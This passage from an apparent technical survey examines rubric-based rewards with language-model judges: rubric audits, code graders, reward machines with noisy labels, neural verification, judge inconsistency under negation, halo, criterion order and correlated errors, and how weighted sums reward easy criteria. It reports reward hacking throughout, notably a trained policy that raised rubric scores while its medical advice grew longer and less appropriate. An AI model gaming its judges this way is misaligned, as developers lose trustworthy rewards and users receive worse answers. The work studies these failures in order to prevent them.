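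These audits replace one set of judge calls with another, and Roy and colleagues warn that judges can agree on a flawed interpretation. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which has models in several roles write criteria for the same prompt, avoids such audits for this reason. Its program removes only exact duplicates and keeps criteria that may conflict, because a model that merged them might introduce its own bias. The paper also argues that similar criteria from several roles may indicate what is important. This is reasonable if the roles are independent, but they may share the tendencies of the underlying model.

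Aich and colleagues tested how well a model finds faults in rubrics. They damaged good rubrics in eight known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the damage, or to answer "none". It was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics. A simple statistical classifier that used 17 measurements, such as the similarity between criteria, reached 75.0%. The classifier had an advantage, because it was given how much each measurement had changed from the undamaged version, while Claude saw only the rubric. Most of the measurements also relied on GPT-5.5. Still, Claude's result suggests that asking a model whether a rubric is sound is not a very reliable check.

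The other option is to have human experts write the criteria. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional questions, required its experts to write criteria that each test one thing and don't repeat each other. Reviewers agreed on the validity of the rubrics 93.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the experts wrote carefully, but it doesn't prove that the criteria are compatible.

### Replacing the judge with code

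A developer can make text-level analysis possible by replacing the judge with code. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models translate written criteria into Python functions. Each function takes an answer and returns a score, using keyword searches, branches, penalties and sometimes standard language-processing tools. For a patient with a penicillin allergy, for example, the code could reward recommending other antibiotics and penalize recommending amoxicillin without a warning. The translation happens once, and scoring then requires no language model.

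They tested how often the code preferred the better of two answers. Guessing would give about 0.50.

| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality (arguments) | HelpSteer (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria, judged by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Best of nine code versions | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 without a rubric | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The fastest code took about 0.009 seconds per answer, compared with 1.7 seconds for the Qwen judge. On the quality of arguments, the best code did as well as GPT-5.5. But the table shows the best of nine versions on each test, and a developer would have to choose one without knowing the results. On HealthBench the versions scored from 0.40 to 0.53, so none was clearly better than guessing. The written criteria did no better there, possibly because they were general one-sentence definitions rather than the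 detailed criteria physicians wrote for each conversation.

Some errors are much easier to find when the reward is written as code. One generated function declared a maximum score of 20, but its positive parts added up to 19, so anyone who added them up could see that full marks were impossible. No such calculation exists for a judge. But a function can also award points for the word "dehydration" wherever it occurs, and Dhole and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to trigger such checks without giving a better answer. A reader can work out from the code exactly which texts earn the reward and see that it rewards the wrong ones.

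A compromise is to use code only for the criteria it can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives each criterion a tag. If a program can extract the relevant content and compare it with a known target, such as a date or a mathematical expression, the tag names the program. Otherwise the criterion is "fuzzy" and goes to a judge. A reader can use the tags to see which criteria can be analyzed exactly.

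### The missing premise

Developers seldom spell out why a rubric with a neural judge should still count as analyzable. The argument might go like this:

1. The combining rule is a short formula, so anyone can work out what it does.
2. The judge affects the reward only through its verdicts, and every verdict is 0 or 1.
3. Therefore, whatever holds for every set of verdicts holds for the reward, whichever network is the judge.
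4. Therefore, a developer can know in advance how the reward treats good and bad answers.

The rule is a short formula if it is a weighted sum or is written in OpenAI's formula language, but not every Python grader is a short formula. The claim that the judge acts only through separate verdicts is false when one judge call scores the whole list. Even separate verdicts may depend on the weights. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, the judge's prompt includes the weight of each criterion. The limits for a given set of weights still hold, but doubling a weight might change the verdicts, and arithmetic can't predict that change.

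When both claims are true, the third statement follows, but the fourth also requires that the judge return 1 when an answer meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't. Without that premise, answer B can earn 1.0 despite its wrong triage, as in the earlier example of a mistaken judge. The proof that a triage verdict of 0 limits the reward to 0.5 is still valid, but the developer wanted to know that wrong triage limits the reward to 0.5, and in this example it doesn't.

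The extra premise can be weaker than perfect accuracy. To guarantee that wrong triage earns at most 0.5, the judge must avoid false positives on triage. Its false negatives on triage and its mistakes on the other criteria don't affect this guarantee. To guarantee that correct triage earns at least 0.5, the judge must avoid false negatives on triage. Verdict-level analysis is useful because it identifies the verdicts that a developer should test most carefully.

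Testing can then give a weaker, statistical guarantee. If the judge wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the answers with wrong triage, their average reward is at most

(1 − ε) × 0.5 + ε × 1 = 0.5 + 0.5ε

With ε = 2%, that is 0.51. But ε depends on which answers the policy writes. A developer measures it on answers from before training, and training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the judge wrongly accepts.

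All engineering proofs depend on assumptions. A proof about a program assumes that the processor works, and people still find it useful. Assuming that a judge is correct is riskier, because reinforcement learning searches for answers with high rewards, whatever the reason for the reward, while a program doesn't usually search for inputs that make the processor fail.

### Reward machines and their labelling functions

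Researchers in robotics and game-like simulations faced a similar problem before rubrics became common. They often write a task as a reward machine, a small diagram of stages with rewards on the arrows between them. It consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, some end states and a set of propositions such as "the robot is at the depot". Two functions define its behavior:

next state = δᵤ(current state, true propositions)

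reward = δᵣ(current state, true propositions)

A labelling function takes what just happened in the environment and returns the propositions that are true. A rubric for a finished answer is in effect a reward machine with a single step. The criteria are the propositions, the judge is the labelling function, and the combining rule is δᵣ.

Most early work assumed a perfect labelling function. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied what happens when the labelling function is imperfect. In their main example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for digging up gold and taking it to a depot. Some cells of its grid contain iron pyrite, which it can't reliably distinguish from gold, so it has only an estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold.

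The simplest method treats any probability of at least 0.5 as certain. One nearby pyrite cell has an estimate of 0.6, so the robot often digs there, assumes it has gold and goes to the depot for nothing.

Independent belief updating, a method that looks more careful, tracks the probability that the robot already has gold, but it treats every dig as a separate chance, even in the same cell. Suppose the estimated probability that a cell contains gold is 0.3. The belief is 0.3 after one dig, 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51 after two, and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k, so ten digs bring it to 0.97. The correct probability is still 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't, and each dig repeats the same possible error. In training, the robot learned to dig in one cell again and again.

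*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, gives a similar example with a cleaning robot. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, but the robot can't tell from outside the kitchen. After t steps outside, the updating rule puts that probability at 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. In the 2024 experiments, the robot often stayed in the entrance hall, where its belief that the kitchen was clean kept growing.

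The method that worked best in 2024 trained a network to estimate the machine's current state directly from the whole history. The network can learn that a second dig in the same cell adds nothing. The gold-mining robot that used this kind of estimate dug in several different cells.

#### What carries over to rubrics

Averaging many scores for the same item, as in the checklist study, can't remove a mistake the judge tends to repeat. If a judge wrongly accepts a certain sentence in 60% of samples, a majority vote over 25 samples accepts it about 85% of the time.

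The gold-mining work also relies on an assumption that doesn't hold in rubric training. The robot received the true reward throughout training and lacked the true labels only when choosing its actions. Li and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the choice of labelling model doesn't change which behavior is best, though a poor model can make learning slower or less successful. In rubric training, the reward comes from the judge's verdicts, so changing the judge changes the goal, and there is no true reward to correct a policy that has only learned to get favorable verdicts.

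Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn the machine itself from unreliable labels. Their system records sequences of events with a probability for each. A logic program then searches for a short machine that agrees with most of the sequences, giving more weight to the more certain ones. When the robot produces a sequence that seems to contradict the current machine, the system learns a new one. Policies trained this way did about as well as those trained with handwritten machines. But the learner receives a signal from the environment showing when a task has ended and whether it succeeded, and rubric training has no equivalent.

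*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest parallel to rubrics. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize simple propositions, such as whether a robot has lifted the red box, and calculated the training reward from its outputs. They used the true reward only to measure the results, never in training. In a grid world, the policies scored between 0.94 and 1.00 out of 1 on three tasks. On a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to find and lift a green box, the average score was 0.61.

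For comparison, they trained a network to predict the reward for each whole task, with no readable rule. With the robot arm, the policy earned high rewards from this network but almost none by the true measure. So a readable rule over small learned conditions did much better than one large learned reward. This was partly because the training data contained few successful examples of the whole tasks, and none for one task, whereas the individual propositions were easier to learn. Lifting a box is also much less open to interpretation than giving correct medical advice, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that ambiguity in the propositions is still a concern.

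### Proofs about formulas that contain networks

If the missing premise is that the judge is right, one might try to prove it. Some methods can prove statements about a neural network for all possible inputs. The obstacle is usually that the statement has to be a mathematical formula. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that must slow down at a stop sign. Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. Their solution is to put a second network into the formula. If f controls the car and g recognizes stop signs, the requirement is

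if g(image) = yes, then f(image) = decelerate

The network g is called a specification network, and such formulas are written in NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language). To check a formula, a program creates a variable for every neuron in both networks and an equation that links it to the neurons in the layer before. A solver then searches for a counterexample, which is an image that breaks the requirement. If the solver proves that none exists, the requirement holds for every possible image.

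Such a proof shows that the car slows down whenever g detects a stop sign, but it does not cover signs that g misses. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different design, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

They tested networks with at most 105 neurons between input and output, and shrank the traffic-sign images to 16 by 16 pixels. For traffic signs, they proved that f always gave the right class when g recognized it. In nearly all the other tests, including every completed one on handwritten digits, the solver found counterexamples. This isn't surprising, because they hadn't trained the networks to meet the requirements, but it shows that ordinary training doesn't guarantee such properties even in very small networks.

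Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, divide the work in a way that resembles verdict-level analysis. Their example is a car on a road 6 units wide, with a changing side wind and a slightly inaccurate position sensor. A small network steers. They first prove that the car stays on the road with any controller c that satisfies

−1.25 < c(x, y) + 2x − y < 1.25

where x and y are the current and previous sensor readings, each between −3.25 and 3.25. This proof involves no network. A solver then shows that the actual network satisfies the condition. A further step connects the two, because the condition is about distances on the road, while the network receives rescaled numbers between 0 and 1.

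For the toddler rubric, it is easy to prove, without analyzing a network, that if the judge returns 0 for every wrong triage, no answer with wrong triage earns more than 0.5. The developer would then have to prove that the actual judge does return 0 for every wrong triage, which is difficult for two reasons. The first is size. Daggitt and colleagues report that specialized solvers have handled networks with up to millions of neurons, but their own example is a toy controller, and a judge is a large language model that reads whole conversations. The second is that "wrong triage" isn't defined by an inequality between numbers, as the car's condition is, and unlimited computing power wouldn't change that. Daggitt and colleagues say that their method doesn't easily apply to language for this reason.

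A developer could use a stronger judge as the definition of an acceptable triage, much as Xie and colleagues used the stop-sign network to define a stop sign. A successful proof would show that the training judge never accepts a triage that the stronger judge rejects, for any possible answer. The stronger judge could still be wrong about when a vomiting child needs a doctor.

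## Whether judge verdicts behave like logical propositions

The formula for the toddler rubric, 0.5t + 0.2s + 0.2h + 0.1d, treats each verdict as the truth value of a proposition. In logic, a proposition has one truth value, which stays the same when the proposition is reworded or placed beside other propositions, and its negation has the opposite value. A judge's verdict is a network's output for a particular text, so it may have none of these properties.

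The limits from verdict-level analysis still hold, because they cover every possible set of verdicts. But developers rely on the laws of logic when they edit a rubric. If they change "fails to mention the risks" at weight −1 to "mentions the risks" at weight +1, they expect the ranking of answers to stay the same. If they combine ten criteria into one prompt to save money, they expect the same ten verdicts as before. Researchers have tested such expectations on fixed sets of answers, not on answers from a policy that had learned to write whatever the judge tends to accept.

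### The same question twice

The simplest requirement is that a judge gives the same verdict when it receives the same prompt twice. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, sent 82 pairs of an answer and a criterion twice to GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. The criteria had several levels, and Luna chose the same level both times for 71 pairs. They also tested Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. About 3% of its verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once in five passes.

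A developer may also switch to a newer version of the judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. GRPO would cancel a change that lowered every score in a group equally. But when verdicts are 0 or 1, a harsher judge changes some 1s to 0s and leaves the other verdicts the same, which changes the advantages.

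### Negation and rewording

Earlier language models sometimes contradicted themselves on simple questions. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), gives the example of Meta's LLaMA-2 70b, which answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?"

Newer models do much better, but not on every kind of sentence. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four logical variants. In one base question, the premises are that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining. The model is asked whether the ground is wet. A variant replaces the first premise with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." A model counts as consistent on a family only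 if it answers all five questions correctly.

GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 was consistent on only 86.6% of the families and GPT-5.4-mini on only 60.3%. GPT-5.4 was least consistent on nested negation, such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", where it scored 50%. High reasoning effort raised this to 94%. On questions about "all" and "some", the same setting lowered consistency from 92% to 20%, because the model answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions that had a definite answer.

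Few rubrics contain double or triple negatives, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about ordinary criteria. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, ran a test closer to rubric grading. They wrote each of 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations as an affirmative requirement, a negated sentence with the same meaning, a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice, …") and a rule with an exception. Six cheaper models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged conversations in Korean.

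With English criteria, the judges gave different verdicts to the affirmative and negated versions in 12.1% of cases, and to the conditional and exception versions in 11.0%. With Korean criteria, the figures were 14.1% and 14.9%. If two wordings mean the same thing, at least one of two different verdicts must be wrong, so a disagreement rate of 12.1% implies, without any human labels, that at least 6% of the verdicts were wrong.

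In one case, a counselor had summarized the conversation at the end, as the criterion required. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted this under the affirmative wording. Under the negated Korean wording, "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing", it returned "violated" and explained that the counselor did summarize. The explanation was true but Haiku had applied the rule backwards, so a person who checked only the explanation would miss the error.

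Stronger judges may mostly avoid the problem. On constructed Korean test cases with English criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 never changed its verdict between affirmative and negated wordings of a criterion, and it changed 2.2% of verdicts between wordings that used a condition and those that used an exception. Claude wrote the criteria and no human checked that the versions were equivalent, but Opus's consistency suggests that the English versions were. Opus also reasoned before answering, which would require more compute for the thousands of verdicts in a training batch.

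Another test reverses the meaning of a criterion and checks whether the verdict changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this for 1,000 HealthBench conversations with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, since an answer that gives no advice about timing fails both "tells the parent to see a doctor today" and "tells the parent to wait". Another model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, but any pairs that an answer can fail together would lower the figures. The judge was also small and fairly old. Even so, rates this low suggest that it often reacted to something other than the criterion's meaning.

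Changes unrelated to negation also affect verdicts. For almost every judge and task in *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 25 judges, rewording the judge's prompt reduced agreement more than resending the identical prompt. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rubric levels, kept each level's definition, and converted the resulting scores back to the original scale. The reversal affected every judge's scores to some degree.

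### Halo and neighboring criteria

The halo effect is the tendency to let a general impression influence judgments of separate qualities. A teacher who likes an essay's argument may also mark its grammar generously. With the toddler rubric, a judge might give a confident, well-organized answer credit for warning signs it doesn't mention.

Halo is hard to measure because good essays often do have both good arguments and good grammar. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the skill. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different skills. When it is high, an essay that gets more points than predicted for one skill tends to get more than predicted for the others.

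The mean halo over the 12 judges was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli had registered the analysis before collecting any data, and the plan compared this mean with the 0.148 found for trained human raters. The judges seemed to have more halo than people. But the human figure came from English essays with different scoring categories, so Sunkavalli had the judges score those essays in the same categories and fitted one model to all the scores for each essay set.

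| English essay set | Judges, median | Judges, range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In this check, no judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human rater. The human halo figures also changed considerably from the range of 0.00 to 0.26 found for the same raters when the model included only human scores, so 0.264 means little unless the reader knows which other scores went into the calculation. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved, partly because the second check came after the first result was known.

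Scoring each skill in a separate call reduced the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16. Some halo probably remains because every call still shows the judge the whole essay. A weighted sum doesn't require verdicts to be statistically independent, but halo makes errors more likely to occur together, and their weights then add up. Halo also undermines the independence assumption behind the class probabilities in Rule Based Rewards.

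#### One criterion per call or the whole rubric

Criteria in the same prompt can also affect one another directly. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) states the requirement that an ideal judge would meet, for any two lists R and R′ that both contain criterion r:

verdict on r when the prompt contains R = verdict on r when the prompt contains R′

On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, gave the same verdict for 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them singly or in a full list. Every verdict stayed the same for only 36% of answers. An 11% chance of a change per verdict is enough to explain this, since 0.887⁹ is 0.34 for a rubric with nine criteria. The judges agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time on identical prompts, so random variation was not the main cause of the changes. The researchers then trained judges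 to give the same verdicts in both arrangements. On HealthBench, this raised agreement from 81.9% to 87.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model but did not help the 32-billion-parameter model.

The order of the criteria matters too. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a criterion's score depended on its position in the list in 58 of 60 statistical tests. Shuffling and voting don't fully solve the problem. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, graded items in fifteen random batches and took the majority verdict for each item. The majority verdict still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions.

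These results show that the two methods differ, but not which is better. *RubricEval* (2026) finds that judging one criterion at a time is more accurate, though slower and more expensive. The extra cost may be smaller than you would expect from the number of calls. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric calls for the OpenAI and Google judges. Their main conclusions were the same with either method.

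### Whether overall verdicts follow from the items

Logic also requires that conclusions follow from what someone has already accepted. Another early example from Cheng and colleagues is Macaw, a question-answering model that answered that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, but answered "no" when asked whether a magpie has wings. A judge can similarly give an overall grade that doesn't match its verdicts on the items.

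This is easy to test with a procedure that medical reviewers use to assess whether a clinical trial's design could have distorted its results. Reviewers answer 22 questions, and published decision rules turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk in each of five areas. The overall rating is normally the worst of the five. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for the answers, the area ratings and the overall rating. They then applied the rules to each model's answers and compared the results with the ratings the model gave directly.

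Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent:

| Part of the assessment | Individual decisions that followed the rules | Assessments with no deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Marking questions as not applicable | 98.88% | 88.99% |
| Area ratings | 87.61% | 46.75% |
| Overall rating | 99.64% | 99.64% |
| All three | | 45.13% |

The 98.88% measures how often the model identified questions that an earlier answer had made irrelevant, not how often it answered correctly. All ten models followed the worst-of rule at least 94% of the time, but they often departed from the more complicated rules for the areas. In the hardest area, Gemini's rating matched its own answers only 58.48% of the time.

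A mismatch doesn't show whether the direct rating or one of the underlying answers was wrong, and the official rules only propose a rating for each area. But applying the rules by program improved accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model, which supports keeping the combining rule out of the judge's prompt. The finding seems to conflict with that of Gunjal and colleagues, whose judge did somewhat better when it weighed the whole list itself. The difference may be that the medical procedure's rules largely define the correct rating, whereas the weights in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics were rough guesses about importance.

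The same problem can go unnoticed within a single criterion. If a criterion requires both warning signs and a time limit for seeing a doctor, the judge has to combine the two conditions internally, and judges also make errors in doing this during training.

### Judges that fail on the same items

Developers sometimes ask several judges and take a majority vote. Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which has probability

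3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If the three judges always fail on the same answers, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the extra judges add nothing. Real judges are somewhere in between. A common summary is the effective number of votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were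 wrong 9.1% of the time.

People disagree on many of these items, so some of the supposed errors are debatable. Kohli also used RewardBench, a set of paired answers with a fixed correct choice. The majority was right 92.7% of the time on RewardBench, but the judges were worth only 1.99 votes.

Better judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was 91% to 93% accurate on 400 pairs of answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.41 independent votes. A mixed panel of six leading and five weaker open models was worth 3.83, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges (91.5% compared with 93.3%). More independent errors are therefore not enough to improve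 a panel's accuracy if the added judges are much worse.

Even a different kind of model may not help. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 cases in which Jev was confident but disagreed with human raters, and checked the verdicts of three ordinary language models. The models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Vague criteria may partly explain this agreement. Human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria didn't mention, and they disagreed among themselves in most of the cases that had several raters. The judges could all have read a vague criterion in the same reasonable way.

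This weakens a common check on a training judge. A developer who compares the judge's triage verdicts with those of another company's model will find errors that only one of them makes, but not errors that both make.

### Why a reliability coefficient doesn't measure correctness

Researchers also borrow reliability statistics from educational testing. One of these, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient or KR-20, measures how strongly the verdicts on different criteria rise and fall together across answers. For K criteria whose verdicts have an average correlation r, it is approximately

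KR-20 ≈ Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

This formula doesn't use the correct verdicts, so anyone can calculate it without human labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that treating the result as a property of the judge can mislead. Zhu assembled short science answers from known statements, so the correct verdict on each of ten criteria was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of them had usable verdicts. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would also have received 0.52, so that value doesn't show that Haiku was a poor judge.

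KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. Zhu varied these differences in a simulation with a constant error rate of 4.72%, Haiku's actual rate, and got values from 0.01 to 0.68. Clustered errors can also raise KR-20. It would have been about 0.47 if Haiku's errors had been scattered at random, but it was higher because they clustered by question and within answers. A judge with a strong halo effect could look more reliable for the same reason.

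Zhu's comparison with the correct verdicts is much more informative than KR-20, which cannot provide a limit on the average reward for wrong triage. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the statements that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. If a judge had the same false-positive rate on triage, the earlier formula would cap the average reward for wrong triage at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.104, or about 0.55.

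Other kinds of consistency also don't guarantee that judges agree with people. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges gave highly repeatable essay scores from a single call. But on three of four English essay sets, even the best judge was further from the human scores than two trained raters were from each other. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with one another but did not increase their agreement with people.

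A good reference answer can reduce the problem. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of exam grading, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores when the rubric contained the official answer. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. Judges that agree can still be wrong, but they are less likely to share a mistake when they only have to compare an answer with a known solution.

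### Which laws a developer can rely on

A well-written criterion is not enough to make a judge's verdicts reliably obey any of the laws. But a program can enforce some of them by controlling which questions it sends to the judge and how it uses the replies.

| Law | How to enforce it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per criterion and answer | Ask once and store the verdict | The stored verdict may be an unlucky one |
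| A criterion and its negation have opposite verdicts | Ask only the affirmative form and calculate 1 − v for the negation | The verdict may be wrong, which makes both values wrong |
| Other criteria make no difference | Use one call per criterion | The general quality of the answer may still influence the verdict |
| Overall results follow from the items | Combine the verdicts with a program | The verdicts on the items may be wrong |
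| Rewording makes no difference | No program can guarantee this | Tests cover only the wordings that someone tries |

Human graders also break some of these laws, so it may be unfair to hold a judge to them. This argument is strongest for halo, where trained raters did no better than language models in the matched comparison. People also disagree about individual criteria. In the six of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets that allowed the comparison, a rater chose the same level as the rounded average of the other raters between 51.4% and 72.6% of the time.

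The reply is weaker for severity and shared errors. The two trained raters of each English essay set differed in average score by about 1% of the scale, while the language models' average scores were spread over 15% to 33% of it. This gap is partly due to comparing 11 models with only two raters, but after Sunkavalli allowed for that, the models' scores still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters' did. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models, although this assumes that annotators are interchangeable. Neither Han and Kim nor Gu and Chen gave their negation questions to people, so there is no direct comparison for negation. Inconsistent human graders may also do less harm, since a student rarely gets thousands of attempts to discover which phrases earn marks.

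## How the combining rule decides which criteria are worth meeting

Even if a judge gave the right verdict on every criterion, a policy could still learn to give worse answers, because the formula that combines the verdicts determines which criteria are worth meeting. In the toddler example, answer B got the triage wrong and still tied with answer A, because its warning signs, hydration advice and disclaimer earned back the 0.5 it had lost. Making up for a failed criterion by meeting other, easier ones is called compensation.

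### A fixed price, however hard the criterion

Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer from the policy meets criterion i. Under a weighted sum, the formula for the average reward is the same as for a single answer, with each verdict replaced by pᵢ. If training raises pᵢ by 0.1, the average reward rises by 0.1 times the criterion's share of the total weight, no matter how hard that improvement was.

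Suppose correct triage has a weight of 0.5 and a disclaimer has a weight of 0.1. The policy gets triage right in 40% of its answers and adds a disclaimer to 20%. Learning enough medicine to get triage right in 50% of answers would raise the average reward by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Learning to add a disclaimer to 95% would raise it by 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. The disclaimer offers the larger gain despite its smaller weight, and the policy can already write one from pre-training.

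*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that when each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, the easy points take much longer to run out with thirty criteria than with four. The paper adds that this argument describes what the reward encourages, which the training algorithm may not find.

### Higher scores and worse medical advice

The same paper reports the most detailed test of the argument. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on medical questions that mostly had 20 to 30 criteria each. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, the figure papers usually report. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer makes the right decision for this user,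 for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, and its grades agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on the benchmark's own measure).

Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of that drop happened early. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved more checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

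The average answer also grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was to avoid a wordy emergency referral. Judges given no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them 65.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 93.6%.

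The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with critical criteria at triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a weak penalty for drift (0.005) | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
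| Sum, with a strong penalty for drift (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The strong penalty for drifting from the original model restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy from learning much. The training data don't seem to be the cause either, since ordinary fine-tuning on published answers that had scored well on such rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3.

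The judge that graded the results wasn't the cause, since GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the models in nearly the same order. But all these runs used the same training judge, so they don't show how much its mistakes contributed.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Tripling the weight of critical criteria recovered none of it, even though that run also removed the points for formatting and duplicate criteria. Giving triage more weight helps only if the policy can improve its triage, and dozens of easy criteria remained. However, adding a single criterion to the sum, that the answer should be direct, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. This result also fits the rival explanation that the rubrics had left out important criteria.

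*From Structure to Validity* (2026), an apparent counterexample, compared combining rules on identical criteria and verdicts and found no consistent gain from reweighting or from a hierarchy. But it scored existing answers, few of which would have been written to collect easy points, so the rules' scores would have differed less. A combining rule that works well in such a test may still fail once a policy trains against it.

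### Testing the incentive before training

Developers can check for this problem without training a model. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made the kinds of changes that trained policies tend to make, and recorded how the reward changed. The figures are in hundredths of the maximum reward.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
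| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

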